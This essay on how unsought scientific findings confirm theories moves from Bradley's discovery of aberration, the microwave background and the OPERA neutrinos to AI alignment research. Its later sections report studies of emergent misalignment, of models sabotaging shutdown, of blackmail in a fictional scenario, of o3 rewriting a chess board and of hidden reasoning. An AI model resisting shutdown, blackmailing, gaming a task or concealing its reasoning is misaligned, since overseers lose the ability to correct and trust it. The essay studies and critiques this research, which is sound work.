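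Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, accepts this objection but keeps much of the idea behind Zahar's test in a view he considers logical, with no essential reference to history. He also rejects Musgrave's alternative, on which evidence supports a theory only if the theory's best current rival does not also imply it. Newton's physics and Einstein's both explain the precession of the equinoxes in a natural way, and Worrall thinks it obvious that the precession supports both, even though it does not favour either.

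Colin Howson's urn example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why using evidence to build a hypothesis can be harmless. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, replacing each one, and concludes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. Although he built this hypothesis from the draws, they support it very well because he already had good reason to believe that the urn holds a fixed mixture and that each draw is independent. The draws settle the proportion but provide little evidence for those background assumptions.

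The same distinction applies to the stars. An astronomer who believes the Earth is still can use Gamma Draconis to measure how far his sphere moves, if it moves, but this gives him little reason to believe that it does. Bradley also took his constant from the stars, so its size alone gave his theory no more support. But he could then compare the constant with the eclipse timings, and he could not adjust the dates or the differences between stars. How much the evidence supports a theory depends on how freely the theory can be adjusted to match it, and a reader can work that out from the theory without knowing anything about Bradley's life.

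### What being unsought adds

John Maynard Keynes thought that the special value of prediction was imaginary. He argued that a hypothesis somebody proposes before seeing the data usually has other grounds in its favour, and that its extra support comes from those grounds rather than from the timing. Much the same is true of effects nobody was looking for. If Molyneux and Bradley had gone to Kew to look for aberration and made the same measurements, the case for a moving Earth would have been just as good.

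Observers are less likely to imagine an effect they aren't looking for. Hooke, Flamsteed, Cassini and Horrebow all looked for parallax and announced that they had found it. Timberlake thinks Hooke "saw what he wanted to see" among the errors of his instrument. Molyneux and Bradley hoped to confirm Hooke's result, so their expectations could hardly have made them see Gamma Draconis moving the wrong way for parallax.

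Following up any oddity carries a higher risk of another kind of error, the false alarm, than testing a single prediction does. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. An unsought effect therefore needs fresh observations, made after the observers know what they are looking for. Bradley had these from Wanstead. Whether an effect was sought affects how much checking the first two conditions require, but it is not a fifth condition.

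### Exploratory experiments

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, describes a kind of experimentation he calls exploratory, whereas philosophers of science had long treated experiments mainly as tests of theories. Scientists typically use it when they have no theory of a subject, or even no settled concepts for describing it. Steinle argues that it follows systematic guidelines and is very important for knowledge. Richard Burian independently introduced the same term in 1997, in a study of how the biologist Jean Brachet used histochemical techniques, which locate substances in tissue by their chemical reactions. Elliott (2007) extended the discussion to nanotechnology.

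Bradley's work fits this description only in part. At Kew, he and Molyneux were testing a prediction with a telescope that could show them little except the star they had chosen. At Wanstead, Bradley observed stars in different positions and looked for a law governing their movement before he looked for its cause. But he already had the concepts he needed. He knew what declination was, how precession changed it and how large his errors were, and he could not have isolated the yearly movement without that knowledge.

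The change of telescope also fits an argument in Franklin's *Exploratory Experiments* (2005), which uses examples from biology to show that "wide" instruments can make exploration more efficient than testing one hypothesis at a time. Graham's second telescope was wide in a similar sense, because it let Bradley compare many stars with little more effort than following one.

Beauchemin and Staley raise the main difficulty, which is whether exploration helps to justify a scientific claim or only precedes the work that does. Bradley's early rules are a reason for caution, because exploration also produced a connection with the equinoxes and a proportion to latitude that failed for most stars. Still, his record of many stars both suggested an idea and then let him test it, and it included stars such as Eta Ursae Majoris that his earlier rules did not fit. Exploration can thus help an effect meet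 the first two conditions. It cannot meet the third alone, because somebody must still derive the size of the effect from a theory and from separate measurements.

Burian's later paper *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* comes closer to that third condition. It describes how scientists from different disciplines support claims about theoretical entities through several independent routes, which corrects the biases of each discipline. Bradley, Manfredi and the observers of Jupiter's moons were all astronomers, but they relied on a plumb line, a clock and the timing of eclipses, and no single fault could have affected all three.

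### What two neighbouring stars would have shown

Bradley nearly missed discovering aberration because he chose a method that was better for finding parallax. In 1718 and 1719, he and Pound watched close pairs of stars. These pairs were excellent for finding parallax because refraction, precession, nutation and a leaning telescope affect both stars almost equally and so cancel when the two are compared, but aberration cancels in the same way.

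Aberration drops out too, and almost completely. For two stars separated by a small angle s, the difference between their aberrations is at most

20.5″ × s,

with s in radians. For a pair 5″ apart this is 0.0005″, and even for stars ten arcminutes apart it is only 0.06″. No eighteenth-century astronomer could have detected either. If Pound and Bradley had persisted with pairs, improving their instruments every year, they would have continued to find nothing.

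Aberration would probably not have stayed hidden for long. Anyone compiling an accurate star catalogue had to measure stars individually and would have found shifts of 20″, as Flamsteed already had. But Bradley himself would not have seen the effect, because his method would have removed it from the quantity he was measuring.

William Herschel, John Herschel's father, began measuring double stars in the late 1770s in the hope of finding parallax. He discovered instead that the stars in some pairs, including Castor, orbit each other. Comparing two stars cancels only the effects common to both, so the method could still reveal an orbit, which changes the spacing between them.

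Choosing when to observe can hide an effect just as well, as Molyneux's plan to concentrate on December and June would have done. So can the analysis. Suppose an astronomer had measured the star evenly through the year and looked only for the best-fitting parallax. If L is the angle the Sun has moved since the December solstice, parallax of size p shifts the star north by −p cos L, and aberration shifts it north by −19.5″ × sin L. The fitted parallax is then

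p = 2 × average of (19.5″ × sin L × cos L) = 0,

because the product is positive for half the year and equally negative for the other half. He would have reported, correctly, that he found no parallax. The aberration would have remained in the residuals, the differences between his measurements and the fitted curve, with a typical size of 14″. He could have discovered it there if he had looked at them, and if he had known that his errors were nearer 1″ or 2″.

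Designing a measurement to detect one signal is often the right decision. Bessel detected a parallax of 0.3″ by comparing neighbouring stars, which Bradley could not have done with a plumb line. But a null result from such a measurement is evidence only about that signal. Observers can make other effects easier to notice by recording each star's position as well as the difference between neighbouring stars, observing on dates when they expect no change, and checking the residuals for patterns.

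### Noise in an antenna

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories were preparing a horn-shaped antenna at Holmdel, New Jersey, for radio astronomy. Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of a body that would emit it. Pointing straight up, the antenna received 6.7 kelvin (K) at a wavelength of 7.35 cm. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 K, and losses in the antenna and radiation from the ground for 0.9 K. They could not explain the remaining 3.5 ± 1.0 K.

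Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson removed a pair of pigeons and their droppings from their horn antenna and taped over its joints, but the noise it picked up hardly changed. The noise came equally from every direction and did not vary with the seasons. At Princeton, Robert Dicke and his colleagues were already building a receiver to look for radiation left over from a hot early universe. The two groups published companion papers in 1965.

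Radio astronomers usually measure a source by subtracting the signal of the empty sky beside it. This removes any radiation that fills the whole sky, just as comparing neighbouring stars removes aberration. Penzias and Wilson wanted to study faint emission from the outer parts of our galaxy, which has no empty sky beside it, so they compared their antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium. This let them see the excess radiation.

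The discovery of the cosmic microwave background counted against the steady-state theory, in which the universe had always looked much as it does now, but it met the four conditions only gradually. In 1966 the Princeton group measured 3.0 ± 0.5 K at a different wavelength and with a different instrument. Radiation left over from a hot early universe should have the spectrum of a body at a single temperature, and the COBE satellite confirmed this closely in 1990, at about 2.7 K. The third condition was the weakest, because Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had estimated a temperature of about 5 K in 1948, but other estimates ran to tens of kelvin. The hot-universe theory predicted the shape of the spectrum much more firmly than its temperature. Supporters of the steady-state theory could attribute the radiation to dust that absorbed starlight and re-emitted it at longer wavelengths, but they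 had to choose the dust's properties to imitate a single-temperature spectrum.

### Neutrinos that seemed too fast

The OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, was built to study how neutrinos change from one type to another. Neutrinos are very light particles that rarely interact with matter, and OPERA received them from the CERN laboratory, 730 km away. In September 2011 its physicists announced that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. Light takes 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to be faster by about 1 part in 40,000. The statistical and systematic errors were each about 7 nanoseconds, and the neutrinos were early by six times the combined error.

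This false result was larger relative to its stated error than Penzias and Wilson's true one, which was only three and a half times its error. But a stated error covers only the faults the experimenters have thought of.

The OPERA team repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. Twenty neutrinos gave an average lead of 62 nanoseconds. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the original pulses, but the signals still went through the same clock and cables. Early in 2012 the team found that a badly connected optical fibre had delayed the timing signal from a satellite receiver. A clock running at slightly the wrong rate had partly offset the delay. A comparison with a neighbouring detector, using natural particles that crossed both, showed that OPERA's timing had been off by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 to the end of 2011. After correction the lead was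 6.5 nanoseconds, which was within the margin of error, and other detectors at Gran Sasso also found no sign of neutrinos travelling faster than light.

The second condition would have been a better guide than more data of the same kind. A particle faster than light gains more time over light the farther it travels, while a faulty cable adds the same delay at any distance. OPERA tested only one distance, but neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away had provided another in 1987. They reached the Earth a few hours before the star's light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. The 1987 neutrinos had far less energy than OPERA's, which could explain the difference if only energetic neutrinos exceed the speed of light, but OPERA's own data showed no clear dependence on energy.

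The table applies the four conditions to the evidence available soon after each announcement.

| Condition | Aberration, 1729 | Antenna noise, 1965–66 | Fast neutrinos, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Two telescopes | Two antennas | One timing system |
| One law across varied cases | Eight stars | Same in all directions, few wavelengths | One distance, and conflict with the 1987 neutrinos |
| Size implied independently | 17″ to 27″, found 20.2″ | A few to tens of kelvin, found about 3 K | No established theory implied it |
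| Rivals need adjustment | Yes | Yes, though less clearly at first | No, a timing fault was enough |

### Are only the successes remembered?

Aberration and the antenna noise are famous because they turned out to be important, so they cannot show how often unsought effects do. For every Bradley there may be hundreds of observers who traced an odd reading to a loose screw, and few of them published. The fact that Bradley's anomaly was real is not a reason to trust another one.

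Famous cases are also weak evidence about method. *State of the field*, a review of the debate over prediction, notes that historians and philosophers have repeatedly reassessed the best-known cases and still disagree about whether the scientists involved gave prediction special weight.

Each of the four conditions rules out a particular way of being wrong, so the case for them does not depend on Bradley's example or on how often anomalies settle disputes. But conditions chosen to fit Bradley's discovery might be loose enough to admit failed claims too. This can be tested on the search for parallax, where records of some failures survive.

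Between 1669 and 1728, astronomers recorded at least seven yearly shifts of stars. Hooke's was an instrumental error, Cassini's for Sirius was probably refraction, and Horrebow's came from clock errors. The other four were, or probably were, aberration: Picard's and Flamsteed's for the Pole Star, the Paris and Bologna timings of Sirius and Arcturus, and the movement of Gamma Draconis at Kew. The second condition, that one law must hold for many stars, would have been enough to exclude the first three, since none of those observers had shown this. It would also have excluded three of the other four until somebody collected more observations.

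The conditions are therefore strict, and applying them rules out or delays real discoveries as well as mistakes. In 1961 the engineer Edward Ohm found about 3 K of unexplained noise at Holmdel, but the uncertainty in his calculation was just as large. He did not pursue it, which was reasonable on his evidence even though the radiation was there. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and they include only shifts that somebody thought worth writing down. A better estimate would require records of every anomaly a group of observers noticed, including those they explained away within a week.

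## What unsought findings can show about the goals of AI models

A large language model is a program that learns to write by training on a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further, rewarding the kinds of answers they want, until it behaves as a helpful assistant. They call a model aligned if it pursues the aims they intended and misaligned if it pursues others. They can observe what a model does but have to infer its goals, much as Bradley inferred the Earth's motion from the stars. "Goal" here means whatever a model's choices tend to bring about across different situations, and implies nothing about what the model feels.

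### Two models that behave alike

Schoen, who works on deceptive behaviour in AI at Apollo Research, mentions an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, both goals led to the same behaviour and the same reward, so the only way to tell which goal the agent had learned was to move the coin.

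AI assistants raise the same problem. One model might be honest because honesty is among its goals, and another because honesty has always earned a reward. Both are honest wherever honesty is rewarded. A third might be honest only while it waits for a chance to pursue a different goal. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

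Passing more tests of the same kind does not help. Suppose a model that shares its developers' aims passes each test with probability p, and a model that only seeks reward passes with probability q. After n independent passes, the evidence favours the first account by a factor of

(p/q)ⁿ.

If p and q are both 0.999, the factor is still 1 after ten thousand tests. This is contrastive underdetermination again, and as with Copernicus and Tycho, the remedy is an observation that is more likely under one account than the other. If a different kind of test lowered q to 0.99, for example, 500 passes would favour the first account by about 90 to 1.

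Some writers have tried to settle what goals AI models have without relying on an unsought finding. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that a schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, while a model that does not scheme needs fairly specific ones, so training should, other things equal, be more likely to produce a schemer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this inference, and the history of astronomy gives a reason for doubting it. There were endless ways to describe the stars as moving around a stationary Earth, but their number did not make a stationary Earth more probable.

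### How emergent misalignment came to light

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialized dataset) to write computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

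The researchers made this discovery while studying whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. Several of them work at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on risky choices described its decisions as "bold", although the training data never mentioned risk. The team then asked the model trained on insecure code to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, and it answered 15. It rated its alignment at 40.

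In *On Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Jan Betley's account of what happened next. Models had so far described their own behaviour fairly well, and this one described itself as misaligned, so the team decided to check. Betley's wife and co-author, Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. It refused, but it gave disturbing answers when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

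Betley called it "a totally accidental finding". That is accurate for the low self-rating, but the team was already looking for misalignment when the harmful answers appeared. Bradley likewise noticed an oddity at Kew, then investigated it with a deliberate programme at Wanstead. The napalm request also resembles Molyneux's plan to observe mainly in December and June, because each was the obvious test and would have missed the effect on its own.

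Before publishing, the team gave a group of other researchers a long list of possible experimental outcomes that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, who led the work, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The team writes in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had predicted such behaviour.

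After publication, several people said online that they had expected the result. The survey is better evidence than their recollections because the respondents answered before they knew the outcome. One commenter had made a prediction beforehand, but thezvi notes that it was only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably.

### Rates and controls

The training set contained 6,000 coding requests, each answered with flawed code and no comment. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. The team also asked it eight selected questions on other subjects, many times each. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure depends partly on which questions the team chose.

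GPT-4o itself judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The team discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted those that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. A model is an imperfect judge, but GPT-4o scored the control models by the same rules, so a general bias towards harsh scores would have raised their rates of misalignment too.

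The controls changed one feature of the training at a time.

| Training data | Misaligned answers on unrelated subjects |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without explanation | 20% on the selected questions |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar effect |
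| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Yes, most often when the questions resembled the training data |
| Number sequences written by an ordinary or helpful model | None or almost none |

The third row is the most informative because its code is identical to that in the first and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intention implied by the assistant's answers is what matters. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program means harm, unlike someone who writes one for a class. The evil-number dataset, of 14,927 sequences, contained numbers such as 666 but no instruction to be evil, which the team had removed before training.

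The effect also varied by model, from nearly absent in GPT-4o mini and low in GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 50 per cent in the more capable GPT-4.1.

### Work on the cause

In June 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that models learn many personas, or kinds of character, from the text they first train on. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthened a feature that corresponds to a toxic persona, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other groups found patterns of internal activity that they could add or subtract to make a model more or less misaligned. On this account, a model learns to write insecure code partly by taking on the character of someone who would write it.

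*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a different cause in its subtitle, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. If that were the only cause, fine-tuning should not misalign a model that has had no safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this on a base model, which has learned from text but has had no training as an assistant. The model gave misaligned answers at a high rate after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code.

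This test was harder to interpret than the others. The base model answered every question with code, so the team had to place the questions inside a programming task. Some answers, such as code that displays "join my cult", could count as either insecure code or misalignment. The team raised the coherence threshold to 95 and checked by hand that most of the remaining cases went beyond bad code. Models trained on insecure code also usually still refused openly harmful requests, which is further evidence against a general loss of safety training.

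It is less clear why training produces a broadly harmful character when a narrow habit would be enough to write bad code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarizes research finding that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and holds up better when disturbed. If so, training would tend to reach the general solution first. A blog's summary is weak evidence, however, and Betley and colleagues still describe the cause as an open question.

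### Emergent misalignment and the four conditions

Emergent misalignment meets the first condition, that the effect is real. The difference between 20 per cent and zero is large. Other groups have also found the effect in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families of models, and with training data on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Some of those datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, but most were written at least partly by another language model. When researchers trained models on incorrect answers written by people, the models gave incoherent answers as well as misaligned ones.

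The finding meets the second condition, one law across varied cases, only in part. Only harmful intent in the training data spreads. The effect grows with the size of the model in most families, though not in Gemma, and is stronger when a question looks like the training examples. In one experiment, the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure. These regularities are useful, but they resemble Bradley's six o'clock rule more than his final law, because nobody can use them to calculate how often the effect will appear with a new model and dataset.

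The third condition fails for the same reason, because no theory implied a rate of 20 per cent, or any other rate, from quantities measured separately. On the fourth, the erosion account fits the base-model result only with an extra assumption, such as that base models go wrong for a different reason. The persona account does better on this condition, but its supporters developed it after the effect was known, and it is loose enough to fit many different rates.

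Even a full explanation of emergent misalignment might not show what GPT-4o's goals were before the fine-tuning. If the model had shared its developers' aims, the new training could have given it a malicious character. If it had only sought reward, it could have treated the insecure code as a sign that its trainers now wanted harm. Both accounts fit the control in which users asked for the flawed code, since complying there is both helpful and rewarded. Like the shifts that Manfredi measured in Sirius and Arcturus, the effect is real but isn't evidence for either side of the larger dispute.

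Experts have interpreted the result differently. Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, told Quanta Magazine that it supports a growing suspicion that all current alignment methods are "highly superficial". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that models learn good behaviours as one connected whole. The data are consistent with both interpretations, but they are evidence against the assumption that narrow training has only narrow effects.

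Emergent misalignment is not evidence of scheming either. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and without a goal. A scheming model would have hidden that behaviour, but Evans points out that an emergently misaligned model gives a pleasant answer one moment and a malicious one the next.

### Resistance to shutdown

A failed test can be as ambiguous as a passed one. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told to allow the shutdown. The prediction that a safe model will comply also assumes that the model can tell which instruction takes priority, so the sabotage is not necessarily a sign of a drive to survive, as many readers took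 it to be. This is another case of holist underdetermination, in which a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and varied the instructions. The table shows its results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down or, in the last row, followed the shutdown instruction after finishing its work.

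| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request arriving only after the maths is finished | 100% |

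With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance under those conditions is very probably below 0.3 per cent. The clearer instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, over 500 runs each.

These variations tested the survival explanation, as the control star had tested nutation. If the model had a drive to survive, its resistance should have been stronger when it faced being wiped, and should have continued after the maths was done. Neither happened. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained most of the behaviour. In 33 per cent of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and in 89 per cent of the much smaller number with one, the model's written reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

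The result does not show that models never resist shutdown. A strong instruction could outweigh a weak drive without removing it, and the DeepMind team allowed for a mild preference of that kind. Palisade had tried clearer instructions and still saw some resistance. The DeepMind team also tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than the team's own. Palisade's side replied that it had never claimed a survival drive and thought the models were mainly trying to finish their task.

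People still disagree about how reassuring that is. Some note that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is already following the reasoning that worries many safety researchers. Others answer that instructions can overrule a goal that came from the user's instructions, but not one that a model carried from one situation to the next. The experiment supports the second group on this test, but it does not show what a model would do after training had given it a lasting goal of its own.

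Other tests have given less reassuring results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed models in a fictional company where an executive planned to replace them and they could blackmail him over an affair. Most blackmailed him even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. Fortune (2026) reported University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, though the researchers did not settle why.

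### The charge of anecdote

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) argues that research on AI scheming repeats the mistakes of an earlier field. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. But the researchers collected the best moments without counting the rest. When Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange.

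The authors, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, find the same weaknesses in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, vague theory and exaggerated interpretation. One widely repeated story has GPT-4 hiring a worker online and lying to him about being blind. In fact a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. In another study, models "hacked" a chess game, and the definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones. (The charge was sound for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games.)

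They also suggest a way to test whether a frightening story has too much influence on how a result is interpreted. A model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down could be compared with one that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. If it wavers equally in both cases, the shutdown result is little evidence of a survival goal. The DeepMind team's experiment followed the same logic by keeping the threat and changing the instructions.

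A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized studies welcomed most of this criticism. He agreed that a claim about how likely a model is to misbehave needs controls, because anyone can produce bad behaviour by asking for it. But he defended using single examples to test a developer's claim that its model always follows certain rules, since one clear violation refutes that claim, however contrived the situation. He is right, but one violation doesn't show how often the model breaks the rules or which goal led it to do so.

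How hard the researchers searched matters too. Someone at Palisade made this point about the group's own work, adding that the shutdown result came from roughly the second set-up they tried. A behaviour found on the second attempt is probably common among similar set-ups, while one that takes thousands of attempts to find may be rare. Readers usually cannot tell which kind a paper reports.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", since a model can play many characters, as an actor can. Their critic replied that this is a reason to use such words, because the character that users normally meet is the one whose safety matters. Both sides could accept that a model's usual character has certain aims if someone has shown that those aims persist outside the scenario in which they appeared.

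The paper rejects the suggestion that the possibility of catastrophe justifies accepting weaker evidence of scheming. It is right about the evidence, but a developer can still take precautions against a danger it considers unlikely. The paper accepts that rapid progress sometimes justifies publishing early, and it singles out the work on emergent misalignment for carefully testing when the behaviour generalizes.

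### Where the comparison with Bradley fails

A language model might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas Gamma Draconis's motion did not depend on whether Bradley was watching. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models distinguished transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations with high sensitivity. They doubt that this amounts to a model knowing that it is itself being tested, but a model that can tell the two apart could behave differently in each. Bradley could rule out an instrumental fault by changing telescopes, but a second test of a model adds little if the model recognizes both as tests, because a model that only seeks reward would pass both.

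Reading a model's written reasoning only partly solves the problem. In one experiment, researchers gave models a hint to the right answer, and the models often changed their answers to match it. They mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. The DeepMind team's tests with changed instructions are therefore better evidence than the thoughts it quoted, because a change in behaviour can be observed even if the reasoning is dishonest or incomplete.

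Models also change much faster than stars. Bradley followed the same stars for twenty years to establish nutation, while the rate of emergent misalignment rose from about 20 per cent in GPT-4o to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using models whose internal settings are public, because anyone can keep an exact copy. Betley and colleagues did this with a Qwen model, which they checked every ten training steps. The versions trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge in their preference for harmful answers after about 40 steps. But the effect tends to be strongest in capable models, and the most capable ones are often not public.

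Researchers who study models have an advantage over astronomers because they can intervene to test a proposed cause directly. Bradley could not stop the Earth to see whether aberration disappeared, but a researcher can train two copies of a model on data that differ in a single respect, or suppress one internal feature and ask the same questions again. This is why the controls for emergent misalignment were so informative after only a few months of work.

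The third condition is still the hardest to meet, because accounts of a model's goals have no counterpart to the eclipse timings. "The model wants to survive" and "the model seeks reward" do not imply a specific rate of any behavior. They can at least imply a direction, as a survival drive did when the DeepMind team raised the threat, and a wrong prediction of direction counts against an account. A numerical prediction would be harder to explain away. Researchers might get one by measuring how strongly fine-tuning activates the toxic persona in some models, working out how the rate of harmful answers depends on that activation, and then predicting the rate for a model they have not yet questioned.
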